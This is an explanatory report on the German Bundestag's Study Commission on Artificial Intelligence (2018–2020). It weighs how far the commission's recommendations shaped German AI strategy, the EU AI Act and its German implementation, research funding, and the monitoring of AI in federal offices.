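# The influence of the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence on German and EU AI policy

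## The Study Commission, its report and its powers

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence (*Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*) was a temporary advisory body of the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of the German federal parliament. From 2018 to 2020, 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 outside experts studied what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for the economy, the state and society. They wrote a report of about 800 pages, with recommendations to parliament, the federal government, the federal states and the European Union. Many later decisions on AI in Germany and the EU resemble its proposals, but several other bodies were also giving advice on AI in those years, so the resemblance alone does not show that the report had an effect.

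### Mandate, members and working method

Section 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure allows it to set up a study commission to prepare decisions on large and important subjects. Experts sit on the commission as members alongside politicians and help write its report. The commission on AI had equal numbers of each. A study commission cannot pass laws, spend money or instruct a ministry. Its recommendations take effect only if someone with the power to act on them, such as a parliamentary majority, a minister or an EU institution, adopts them through the ordinary procedure.

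Official sources give two dates for the start of the commission. The Bundestag (2020), in its English executive summary of the report, gives 26 June 2018. The federal government's reply to a parliamentary question, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2020), dates the Bundestag's decision to 28 June. Both dates could be right if the first is that of the motion, printed paper 19/2978, and the second that of the vote. In its founding decision, the Bundestag told the members to draw up "concrete proposals" for political decision-makers and to say where the state needed to act at national, European and international level, so advice on EU policy was part of the task from the start.

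Daniela Kolbe of the Social Democrats (SPD) chaired the Study Commission. Her party then governed in coalition with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), while the liberal FDP, the Greens, the Left Party and the right-wing AfD were in opposition. The CDU/CSU member Nadine Schön told the plenary that the experts included professors, start-up founders and theologians, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record (*Stenografischer Bericht*, 2020). Some of the experts were aligned with parties. In the same debate, the SPD's René Röspel thanked four of them by name as "our" experts, and some experts later signed objections with a party group.

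Six project groups did most of the detailed work. The groups on business, government and health met from February to September 2019, and the Study Commission published summaries of their provisional results that December. Groups on mobility, on media, and on work, education and research followed. The members deliberately described AI rather than defining it, and concentrated on systems that learn from data. Because of the pandemic, they later did much of their work by video conference and had to cancel a trip to Russia and Finland. The deputy chair, Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU, counted around 270 people who contributed directly or indirectly.

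The Study Commission handed over its final report on 28 October 2020 (Bitkom, 2020). The Bundestag published it as printed paper 19/23700. According to Sauer, the members themselves drafted about 500 pages of text. More than 90 pages contain dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*), in which some members reject part of what the majority adopted.

### Recommendations and dissenting opinions

Mario Brandenburg of the FDP counted more than 230 proposals in the report. Their common starting point is "human-centred AI", meaning that applications should above all serve human well-being and dignity. The Bundestag's executive summary of the report calls for uniform regulation throughout Europe and for sector-specific supervision, in which the authorities already responsible for a field, such as medicine or transport, also oversee its use of AI. The report recommends that Germany, together with other European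 states, put far more money into AI research. It also recommends that public authorities regularly check AI results for discrimination where equal treatment matters most, such as in granting social benefits. It calls on legislators to update co-determination, the right of employees' representatives to share in certain company decisions, to cover the introduction and further development of AI systems. Other proposals include voluntary and revocable release of health data for research, experimental spaces for new applications, legal limits on political microtargeting and a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The commission's members saw no urgent need for new law on liability.

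There was wide agreement on general aims of this kind, but the parties disagreed on how strictly to regulate, how freely companies should use data, and whose interests AI policy should put first. They set out these differences in the plenary debate of 5 November 2020 and again in the research committee on 18 November. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), which deals with an AfD motion, records the committee's discussion.

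| Party group | Position on the report | Main points of difference |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (governing) | Supported it | Against fine-grained risk classes; for "data care" in place of collecting as little data as possible |
| SPD (governing) | Supported it | For several levels of regulation according to risk; against weakening data protection law |
| FDP | Supported it | Against regulating AI in advance; wanted more optimism about technology |
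| Greens | Supported it | For clear rules on AI in social media; found the work on research too thin |
| AfD | Approved it, with added opinions | For one central AI campus; called debates on non-discriminating algorithms and sustainability ideological |
| Left Party | Abstained | For more weight on the common good and stricter rules as risks rise; against analysing learners' personal data with AI |

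The sharpest regulatory dispute was over risk classes. Authorities would sort AI systems into these classes before use, with stricter duties for the more dangerous systems. The Data Ethics Commission, an expert body the federal government had appointed in 2018, had recommended this approach. The executive summary records only that the idea "was controversial".

The signatures on the dissenting opinions show that some experts were close to the party groups. Six expert members signed the CDU/CSU dissent on data together with eight members of parliament. One expert, Florian Butollo, joined two Left Party members in rejecting the chapter on business and work. A later law can follow one party's dissenting opinion and depart from the text the majority adopted, so tracing the report's influence requires checking which text a decision matches.

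Peter Felser of the AfD described the result as the lowest common denominator of all the party groups. He was an opponent criticising a report that his own group had approved, but his description fits its treatment of risk classes. Where the members could not agree, the government received competing proposals and could choose among them.

### The written question of April 2020

The Greens tried to get the government to act before the final report existed. They submitted a *Kleine Anfrage*, a list of questions from a parliamentary group that the federal government must answer in writing. They explained that, to their knowledge, the government had never taken up the recommendations of an earlier study commission, on the internet and digital society, and they blamed this in part for years of standstill in digital policy.

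Of the 30 questions, 25 dealt with the interim recommendations on business, government and health. The Greens asked, for example, whether the government would check the AI used by public authorities according to risk class, create a funded five-year strategy for AI in health care, and let patients refuse the use of AI. For many of the proposals, they also asked who in the government was responsible and how much money was available.

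The government answered all 25 together and gave no view on any of them. It replied that it did not base its actions on provisional reports or assess them in public, since this would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag debate and its own work on the AI strategy. The government had adopted this strategy, its federal programme for AI, in November 2018 and was now updating it. The update would draw on all available reports and recommendations from relevant national and international bodies. The government was in contact with the European Commission about AI, but thought that any exchange about the Study Commission's results should wait for the final report.

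The timetable in the same answer weakens the government's otherwise reasonable case for waiting for a finished text. The government intended to complete the update in the first half of 2020, but the Study Commission was not due to report until after the summer recess. If both had kept to plan, the government would have declined to comment on the interim results and then finished updating its strategy before the final ones arrived. It actually adopted the update on 2 December 2020, five weeks after the handover, which left time to consult the report but very little to build a strategy on it.

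### The plenary debate and the end of the procedure

The Bundestag debated the final report for an hour on the morning of 5 November 2020. Fifteen members spoke, none of them a minister. Kolbe urged each specialist committee to read the chapters in its field and asked the Bundestag to implement the report quickly. Brandenburg told the coalition and the government that it was now up to them to act. Members of other parliamentary groups called the report a beginning.

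The Bundestag formally finished with the report after the debate, when its president, Wolfgang Schäuble, stated that no group had tabled a motion and that the house had thereby taken note of the report (printed paper 19/23700). The party groups had cast their votes inside the Study Commission, and the Bundestag voted on none of the recommendations. The debate also didn't lead to a follow-up body, a deadline or a request that the government report back. The closest thing to a follow-up was within the CDU/CSU group, which had made Ronja Kemmer, its lead member on the Study Commission, its representative for AI.

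The research committee discussed the report on 18 November as background to the AfD's motion for a central AI campus. Every other group rejected the motion. Members also gave their verdicts on the commission's two years of work. The government's representatives told them that the existing AI strategy should continue without revision.

Supporting a recommendation in the Study Commission evidently did not commit a party to vote for it when another party proposed it. In spring 2021, the FDP tabled a motion with 18 demands on AI. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021) on this motion summarises them, and at least three repeat the Study Commission's interim recommendations almost word for word, as the Greens had quoted them a year earlier. These three are for changes in competition law to give companies better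 control over their own data and set clear rules for dominant platforms; a start-up ecosystem built on regional clusters, venture capital and less bureaucracy; and anonymised data from public authorities in machine-readable form, free of licences. All the other groups voted against the motion in committee on 5 May 2021, including those that had supported the same proposals in the Study Commission. The SPD argued that the government was already meeting some of the demands, and the Greens said the motion lacked a European initiative.

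The legislative term ended with the federal election of September 2021. The outgoing Bundestag had finished with the report by taking note of it, so the new Bundestag had no pending business from it.

Later motions on AI give little sign that the report was still being used as a reference. A 2020 Bundestag paper on the European Commission's white paper on AI had mentioned the Study Commission, whose recommendations were due that autumn. Four years later the research committee considered a CDU/CSU motion calling for more computing power and support for large AI models. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024) lists the motion's nine demands and each group's arguments. The speakers referred to the government's 2018 strategy and to a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, but never to the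 Study Commission. Yet two of the committee's rapporteurs, Anna Christmann of the Greens and Petra Sitte of the Left Party, had spoken in the 2020 debate on the Study Commission's report.

Later motions respond to newer developments. *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz et al., 2025), a Green motion, starts from the EU AI Act and calls for Germany to implement it faster. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer et al., 2026), another Green motion, begins with generative systems, which produce content, and agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own. *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the Bundestag held its first debate on a Green motion to limit the risks of powerful AI systems. These motions share subjects with the 2020 report, but no link to it is established.

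### Documented influence and agreement without a shown link

Documented influence means that the papers behind a later decision name the Study Commission, or that the decision can be traced to one of its recommendations in another way, such as through shared wording. Agreement without a shown link means that a decision matches a recommendation but no source connects the two. The Commission's report may still have played a part in such cases, since politicians and officials do not record everything they read, but the match alone cannot establish that.

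According to a Bundestag report, the government told the research committee in May 2021 that it had taken the Study Commission's recommendations into account when updating its AI strategy. This documents influence only weakly, because the government named no recommendation and no passage that had changed because of one. It also said that the update drew on seven expert forums of its own, among other things. The best-known figure in the update is an increase in planned federal AI spending from three to five billion euros by 2025. According to the same report, this increase carried out a decision that the coalition parties had taken on 3 June 2020, almost five months before the Study Commission handed over its final report. The final report therefore cannot have caused the increase, although the Study Commission also called for more research money.

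Statements by participants need similar care. In the plenary debate eight days after the handover of the final report, Hansjörg Durz, a CDU/CSU member of the Study Commission, cited two laws as proof that the coalition was already implementing the Commission's recommendations. The first was a reform of competition law, which he hoped to see finished by Christmas. A bill that far advanced can hardly have begun with the final report, although the interim recommendations of 2019 had asked for changes in the same field and could have contributed. The second was a planned clause to give researchers access to data from social networks, as part of a reform of the Network Enforcement Act, the German law on unlawful content on such platforms. This link is more plausible, because Durz tied a specific proposal in the report to a clause that the coalition had yet to write into the bill. Still, the claim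 comes from a politician who had helped write the report and had an interest in showing that it mattered.

Timing can thus rule out some claims of influence, and close wording can support others, but neither rules out a common source. The Study Commission evaluated the work of the Data Ethics Commission, and its executive summary places its work alongside the government's strategy and the European Commission's white paper of February 2020. Any of these could explain why a later law resembles the report.

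## Germany and the EU AI Act

The Study Commission submitted its report in October 2020, just under six months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The German government took part throughout the three years of negotiations that followed, so the report's recommendations could have entered the law at several points.

### What the Study Commission recommended

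The Study Commission called for uniform European rules and sector-specific supervision, and it considered new liability law not urgent. All three positions are relevant to the AI Act. According to the Bundestag's summary of the report, the Commission also recommended that legislators review the existing law in each sector and add requirements for AI wherever a particular use creates additional risks.

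The Study Commission was more specific in its report's chapter on risk. Two members, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the SPD's René Röspel, republished extracts from it word for word (Schröder and Röspel 2020). In these extracts, the Study Commission asked Germany to work for a common EU strategy on AI risks, starting from the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a consultation document. It named certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments as possible instruments. The Study Commission warned against treating all AI systems as suspect and wanted requirements only for high-risk applications, with transparency requirements that depend on how critical a system is in its particular use.

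### The dispute over risk classes

The term "high-risk applications" does not specify who decides that a use is risky, or whether they decide in advance for whole categories of systems. The Data Ethics Commission had addressed this in October 2019, when its 75 recommendations included an EU regulation for algorithmic systems. Researchers discussed the proposal in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*. The regulation would distinguish five levels of potential harm, with duties that increase with each level. The AI Act later used a similar scale with four classes.

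| Potential for harm | What the Data Ethics Commission proposed | Nearest class in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: none or minimal | No special rules | Minimal or no risk: hardly any new duties |
| Level 2: some | Transparency duties and later checks | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots |
| Level 3: regular or significant | Also approval before use | High risk: requirements and an assessment before sale |
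| Level 4: serious | Also continuous monitoring by authorities | No separate class; high-risk rules apply |
| Level 5: untenable | Complete or partial ban | Prohibited practices |

Supporters of risk classes argue that they keep regulation proportionate, because most systems are harmless and face no new duties, while the makers of dangerous ones have to show that their products are safe before anyone is harmed. The SPD and the Left Party took this position in the Study Commission.

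When the Data Ethics Commission presented its report, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected that existing law on contracts, discrimination, liability and data protection should be enough in most cases. In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), Bitkom complained that the proposal assigned a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine, and predicted overregulation that could defeat the aims of the government's AI strategy. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the Data Ethics Commission had used the drinks machine to illustrate its lowest level, where it wanted no special rules.

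A better objection came from a researcher quoted by the Science Media Center, who praised the report but regretted its emphasis on law, given that computer scientists know how varied algorithms are and that their uses cannot be foreseen. If the same software can sort holiday photos or job applicants, a class assigned to it in advance may be wrong for one of those uses. In the Study Commission, the CDU/CSU and the FDP were the sceptics. Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, sat on the commission as an expert, so the industry's view was also represented.

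The text the majority adopted suited both camps. Companies could point to its warning against blanket suspicion. Schröder, who had been on the national board of the trade union ver.di, compared the report with his union's demands in a traffic-light table (Schröder and Röspel). He marked the demand for a binding check for dangers before any AI goes into use as green.

### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems largely by how they are used, which partly answers the objection about prediction. It bans practices such as manipulating people subliminally or exploiting the weaknesses of children.

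A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may serve a purpose listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants, checking creditworthiness or deciding on asylum. Or it may be a safety component of a product that already needs an independent check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. They then assess for themselves whether the system meets the requirements or, in certain cases, call in an outside testing body.

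The number of systems in this class is uncertain. When it drafted the law, the European Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of systems to fall into it. *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a study of 628 German AI start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used a language model to classify the riskiest use of each company's product, and people then checked every result. The institute considered it impossible to reliably quantify the distribution in Germany as a whole.

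The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, because they have many uses and so do not fit a scheme based on use. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally. The Study Commission had deliberately concentrated on systems already in use or realistic within a few years. Its recommendations on risk start from the individual application, so they offer little guidance on general-purpose models.

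The Act's risk classes are closer to the Data Ethics Commission's proposal than to anything the Study Commission agreed on. The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 described the Data Ethics Commission's five-level scale, citing it as an example of the national plans that might fragment the single market without a common European law. The European Commission therefore knew of the German scale eight months before the Study Commission reported, though this does not prove that the EU copied it.

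### The Bundestag's opinion on the White Paper

The Bundestag adopted its own position on the White Paper on 11 September 2020, almost seven weeks before it received the Study Commission's report. The French version of the decision, *L’Intelligence artificielle de l’avenir en tant que clé de réussite d’une Europe* (2020), mentions the Study Commission three times. The Bundestag announced the commission's report and asked the government to take the findings into account when updating the AI strategy.

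The remaining mention concerns the White Paper's two risk classes, high and low. The Bundestag doubted that two were enough and wanted the decision to draw on the recommendations of both the Data Ethics Commission and the Study Commission. The Study Commission's report in October did not settle how many classes there should be.

Much else in the opinion agrees with the later report. The Bundestag rejected a single set of rules for everyone and asked for AI rules that fit the existing law in fields such as medicine and road traffic. It opposed parallel structures and was sceptical about a central European supervisory body for AI, preferring closer cooperation between existing authorities. The Bundestag adopted the opinion before the final report, so the report cannot be the source of these positions. The same party groups were working on both texts that year, which is enough to explain the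 agreement.

In its opinion, the Bundestag asked the European Commission to judge risk by the probability of damage as well as its severity, and the Act defines risk as the combination of the two. This match is not evidence of German influence, because engineers and product-safety lawyers had long used the same definition. The EU partly departed from the Bundestag's position on supervision by making the AI Office a central supervisor for general-purpose models.

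### German positions from 2021 to 2024

The AI Act began as the European Commission's own plan. According to the Bundestag's research service, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a law on AI in her political guidelines for 2019 to 2024, and the White Paper followed. The European Commission's proposal, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates zur Festlegung* (2021), dates from 21 April 2021. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission referred to the White Paper, a public consultation with 1,215 contributions and its own group of experts, but did not name the Study Commission.

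The German government changed during the negotiations. In their coalition agreement of late 2021, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP backed a risk-based approach with several levels, although the FDP had argued against advance regulation a year earlier. The three parties also wanted EU law to rule out identifying people in public spaces by their faces or other physical features (biometric recognition). This went further than the Study Commission's summary, in which the commission asked only for fundamental rights to be weighed carefully when authorities use AI for public safety.

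The AfD asked the new federal government about the draft in a written question. In its answer of 2 May 2022, *Geplante EU-Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für die Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the government supported a risk-based approach in principle but had not finished examining individual cases and sectors. It agreed that systems for selecting staff belong in the high-risk class because they endanger applicants' fundamental rights. It repeated the coalition's position on biometric recognition and welcomed labels for chatbots and deepfakes. It thought the member states most needed to settle the scope of the law, the definition of an AI system and the length of the lists of banned and high-risk systems.

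The government did not mention the Study Commission in this answer or use its recommendations to justify its position, although the answer covers subjects on which the commission had made recommendations. The government wrote that it generally relied on its own expertise when negotiating and assessing EU law. The AfD had asked about attempts by foreign states to influence the draft, so this remark was probably not aimed at parliament's advisers.

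On 6 December 2022 the Council, where the member states' governments vote, unanimously adopted its position on the draft. Germany agreed but said in a statement for the record that there was room for improvement. In its answer to a later question, published by the Bundestag in August 2023, the government said it had based its position on the Council text and this statement from then on. No link between this step and the Study Commission has been established.

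The Left Party introduced a motion for the Bundestag to adopt a new formal opinion, which the government would have had to consider in the negotiations. Petra Sitte, a former member of the Study Commission, was listed first on the motion. The digital committee issued its report on the motion, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), on 14 November 2023, only weeks before the negotiations ended.

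By then the dispute had moved to foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. In a joint paper that became public in November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They argued that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The argument resembles the Study Commission's insistence on judging a system in its particular use. This resemblance does not show that the Commission influenced the paper, because the argument was also common in industry and the three governments had young AI companies to protect.

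In December 2023, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, contrary to the three governments' main demand. They kept a code of practice as one way for providers to show that they comply. Germany also got less than the coalition had wanted on biometric recognition. The Act bans the police from using it to identify people in public in real time but allows exceptions, for instance in searches for missing persons or suspects in serious crimes.

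Germany hesitated until the end of January 2024, when the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, dropped his reservations. On 2 February, the ambassadors of all member states approved the compromise. The Council formally adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. No source connects Germany's approval to the Study Commission's report.

### The German implementing law

An EU regulation applies directly, but each member state has to name the authorities that will enforce it. The deadline for doing so was 2 August 2025, as the German government acknowledged in its bill. Germany missed it by almost a year. The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March 2026 and passed it on 11 June. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, cleared it in July, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement by the TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies. The official text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's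 *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 28 July, and the law took effect the next day.

Germany's central body for the AI Act is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The agency receives complaints, answers questions about the Act, and runs a test environment in which small companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Authorities that already supervise a field remain responsible for AI in it, such as the financial regulator BaFin for banks and the media authorities of the federal states for media. The agency coordinates their work through a new competence centre. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls this arrangement a "hybrid approach". The agency also supervises AI in areas that have no specialised authority, including systems for managing workers and certain systems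 in education and critical infrastructure. *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls this role residual competence.

This is close to what the Study Commission recommended. Its members wanted sectoral authorities to do most of the supervising because of their expertise, and the agency gives the same reason for the hybrid approach. The word "primarily" in the recommendation also allows for a central body where no sectoral authority exists. But the Act had already settled much of the question. It generally assigns supervision of AI in regulated products and in finance to the authorities that enforce the existing rules, and a member state needs a good reason to depart from this. German legislators would probably have arrived at a similar design without the Study Commission.

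The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records the party groups' arguments in committee, and no speaker in this account refers to the Study Commission. The CDU/CSU praised the law for using existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy. The AfD, which counted six federal and 16 state authorities, 43 new posts at the agency and 49 million euros in extra costs a year, voted against it. The Greens also voted against it, because they thought the supervisors too weak and short of resources. The Left Party, which abstained, doubted the independence of a special supervisory chamber whose members, in its view, would be the same people as the agency's leadership.

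There is at least continuity in the people. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU, a former member of the Study Commission, signed the committee's report as its chair. Dehmel, the former expert member, commented on the vote for Bitkom in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*. She called the network of authorities pragmatic but warned of a patchwork if the 16 states do not act together, for example where their own public bodies use AI. Both knew the 2020 recommendations well and may have had them in mind, though neither said so in these papers.

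The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD added a requirement to the law that the government evaluate the new structure within 18 months, and again within three years, and report to the Bundestag each time. In a resolution that the Bundestag adopted together with the law, the digital committee also committed to discussing the Act with outside experts every six months. The Bundestag had made no such arrangement for the Study Commission's report.

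### Changes to the Act in 2026

While Germany was setting up its authorities, the EU was amending the Act through the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to its digital laws. The headline of Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026) indicates that the amendments delayed part of the Act. Other parts started on time. According to Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026), new transparency rules for certain AI systems and AI-generated content have applied since 2 August 2026, and authorities can punish violations.

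The German and French governments called on the EU to postpone the rules for high-risk systems by a year at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The European Commission presented the omnibus the following day, so the joint call can hardly have shaped the draft, but it gave the draft the public backing of the two largest member states. Opinion in Germany was divided. A text put before the Bundesrat described the Act as hindering innovation and needing further changes, but its explanatory note rejected the idea that the Act threatened the economy as a whole. In the Bundestag, the Left Party urged the government to resist any postponement.

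One amendment matches the Study Commission's 2020 recommendation to keep each sector's existing rules and add requirements for AI. According to the Bundestag committee report, the omnibus moves machinery to a different list in the AI Act. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to products on this list, and the EU writes them into the product's own law instead. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation.

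Some wanted to take more sectors out of the Act in this way. TÜV AI.Lab's *KI in sektoraler Regulierung* (2026) examined 12 EU laws on individual sectors and found AI-specific requirements only in the machinery regulation, which covered only some aspects. It concluded that a "sector exit" would in effect deregulate high-risk systems. TÜV AI.Lab belongs to the testing industry, which stands to gain from mandatory checks, but anyone can verify its count in the legal texts. The Study Commission's members had asked for additions to sector law, so a transfer without those additions would follow only half of their advice.

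### Liability

The Bundestag and the Study Commission both wanted to keep the basic liability system, but they disagreed on whether AI required changes to it. In its September opinion, the Bundestag called for targeted changes because a court can't always tell from existing law whether a self-learning system is defective. It also wanted providers of high-risk systems to pay for damage even when they are not at fault, as German law already requires of vehicle keepers. In October, the Study Commission saw no urgent need for AI-specific liability rules. It asked for technical standards that make the processes inside AI systems traceable, so that an injured person can prove what happened.

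In September 2022 the European Commission proposed special rules in an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a provider's or user's fault had caused the damage. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement, and it did so later that year.

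The EU therefore has no separate liability law for AI, an outcome the Study Commission had considered acceptable. This resulted from deadlock among the legislators, and there is no evidence that they had adopted the Study Commission's view. However, the EU revised its general directive on product liability in 2024. The directive now expressly covers software, including AI, and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

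## Research funding, federal offices and works councils

Germany negotiated the EU AI Act with 26 other member states, but the Bundestag and the federal government could carry out other recommendations of the Study Commission alone or with the federal states. These include recommendations on research funding, AI in federal offices and employees' rights when companies introduce AI.

### Research funding

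The Study Commission asked for far more money for AI research. It also asked for European research centres, permanent basic research at universities, and "moonshots", ambitious projects that serve society.

Before the final report appeared, the coalition had decided to raise planned AI spending from three to five billion euros. The federal government told the Bundestag in May 2023 that the extra two billion came from item 43 of the June 2020 economic stimulus package. According to a Bundestag paper, the update to the AI strategy responded to developments since 2018, especially the pandemic.

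The interim recommendations of 2019 probably did not prompt the increase either, because the project group responsible for research started later. The larger budget therefore matches the report, but no link between them has been shown. When the government told the research committee in 2021 that it had taken the recommendations into account, it may have meant smaller items in the update.

The government provided and spent the money slowly. By May 2023 it had provided 3.5 billion euros in additional funds for the strategy: 500 million in each of the budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and the two billion from the stimulus package. This was 1.5 billion short of the five billion announced. Of the 3.5 billion, the government had spent 1.28 billion and committed another 1.5 billion for 2023 to 2025, while about 720 million had no project yet. These figures exclude AI research that ministries and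 universities pay for from their regular budgets.

It is also hard to tell what the money achieved. On the day the cabinet adopted the update, Bitkom (2020) complained that the update lacked clear priorities and targets for measuring the success of its many projects.

The government saw less of a problem in basic research than the Study Commission did. In *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung, Anja Karliczek, zur Künstliche Intelligenz*, the research minister, Karliczek (2021), told the Bundestag that Germany was in the top tier in many fields, particularly basic research, but her example was mRNA technology rather than AI.

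The policy that most closely matches the Study Commission's report is the permanent funding of university AI centres. The federal government and the states have provided this funding since July 2022 to five centres, in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen, Dortmund/Bonn and Dresden/Leipzig, which previously depended on fixed-term project grants. The government's 2018 strategy already included plans to expand its AI centres, so the Commission did not originate the policy. It may have strengthened the case for permanent funding, but no link has been established.

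The federal government and the states also fund the programme "Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education". It trains future specialists and helps universities use AI in teaching, so it does not meet the demand for basic research.

The Study Commission's influence on European centres and moonshots is less clear. ELLIS, a European network of researchers in machine learning, set up its first institute in Tübingen in 2023, with a private foundation as a major donor. The environment ministry has funded "AI lighthouse" projects on climate and resources since 2019. These resemble small moonshots, but they began before the Study Commission reported.

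The strategy's funding period ended in 2025. That November, the Bundesregierung (2025) stated that the strategy's overarching goals still applied and that it was pursuing them partly through the Hightech Agenda, its new research and technology programme. One large item is computing power. In the Left Party motion *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) objected to a government plan to support an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre, with 800 million euros. They considered AI computing a speculative bubble. No link is established between this plan and the Study Commission's call for European centres.

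### AI in federal offices

The Study Commission wanted the state to monitor its own AI systematically, inform citizens about it and regularly check its results for discrimination. Its project group on government also wanted authorities to check systems according to risk class. Lemke and colleagues cite the Netherlands as an example of what can go wrong, because authorities there unlawfully demanded social benefits back from people whose names they had not identified as Dutch.

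The Left Party did the most to keep parliament's attention on these recommendations, although it had abstained on the report. From 2022 it sent the government a series of written questions about AI in the ministries and the agencies below them. Petra Sitte, a former member of the Study Commission, was among the lead signatories in 2023 and 2024.

In the introductions to its questions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the party accused the government of using more and more AI without applying the recommendations of the Study Commission, the Data Ethics Commission and the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts. This gave the party the impression that authorities used AI without systematic risk assessment, protection against discrimination or evaluation.

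| Government's answers | AI applications, as the Left Party counted them | What the government said about risk classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 80 | A test phase would include developing suitable models |
| 2023 | More than 100 | The test phase was continuing |
| July 2024 | More than 200 | It referred to tables in the annexes |
| November 2025 | No new total; the government referred to a public register | Each authority classifies its own systems under the AI Act |

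Two of the party's dates are wrong. In 2025 it dated the count of more than 200 to January 2024, but the Bundesregierung (2024) sent the answer with that figure on 3 July. It also dated the count of more than 100 to January 2023, although the first answer it cited for this figure is from May.

The totals are best read as minimum figures. In 2023 and 2024 the government listed only systems that authorities use specifically to make automated or partly automated decisions or to recognise patterns. It left out AI components in ordinary software such as firewalls. It also withheld most information on the police and intelligence services, even in classified form, because it feared that details would reveal their methods. In 2025 it extended this restriction to the defence ministry. The Bundestag therefore has little information about some of the systems that could intrude most on people's rights.

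The rise from 100 to 200 may overstate how fast AI use grew, because the Left Party's main question expressly included generative AI in 2024 but not in 2023.

The Left Party's main complaint was that the government had not applied a model of risk classes. The Study Commission as a whole had left the dispute over risk classes open, so on this point the government departed more clearly from the Data Ethics Commission. The calls for monitoring, public information and checks for discrimination support the charge better.

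#### Classification by the authorities themselves

The government never presented the risk model it had promised in 2022. In May 2023 it cited one example of progress, guidelines that labour and social administration authorities had adopted as a voluntary commitment. This was the field in which the Study Commission had most wanted checks for discrimination.

By November 2025 the government was relying on the AI Act. Each authority now examines its own systems and assigns them to the Act's risk classes, with help available from the Bundesnetzagentur and a new advice centre within the government. An authority knows its own work better than an outside inspector does, but it also has a reason to choose a lower risk class, because it wants to use the system and a lower class means fewer duties.

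The government reported that no federal authority uses AI for practices the Act bans. It referred questions on discrimination to an annex and withheld part of the answer for security reasons. It planned no further central bodies for AI in the federal administration.

#### Register, guidelines and advice centre

The *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (MaKI, "marketplace of AI possibilities") is the closest match to the Study Commission's call for public information. Anyone can look up federal AI systems in this register, including their purpose and the risk class the authority has chosen. The register also helps authorities find systems to reuse, which avoids duplicate development. Five states and several municipalities have tested it, and the government wants to extend it nationwide.

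It is less certain whether authorities must enter their systems in the register. The Left Party called it voluntary and asked whether the government planned a complete and compulsory one. The government did not answer yes or no. It said that MaKI was the basis for a national transparency register and that the ministries had agreed on rules for entries, with exceptions for security and secrecy. The exceptions suggest that authorities are normally expected to enter their systems, but the government did not mention a legal duty or a penalty. The Left Party had pointed out in 2024 that the Netherlands had kept a nationwide register since 2022.

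The AI Act also requires public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. This requirement does not cover the many systems in lower risk classes.

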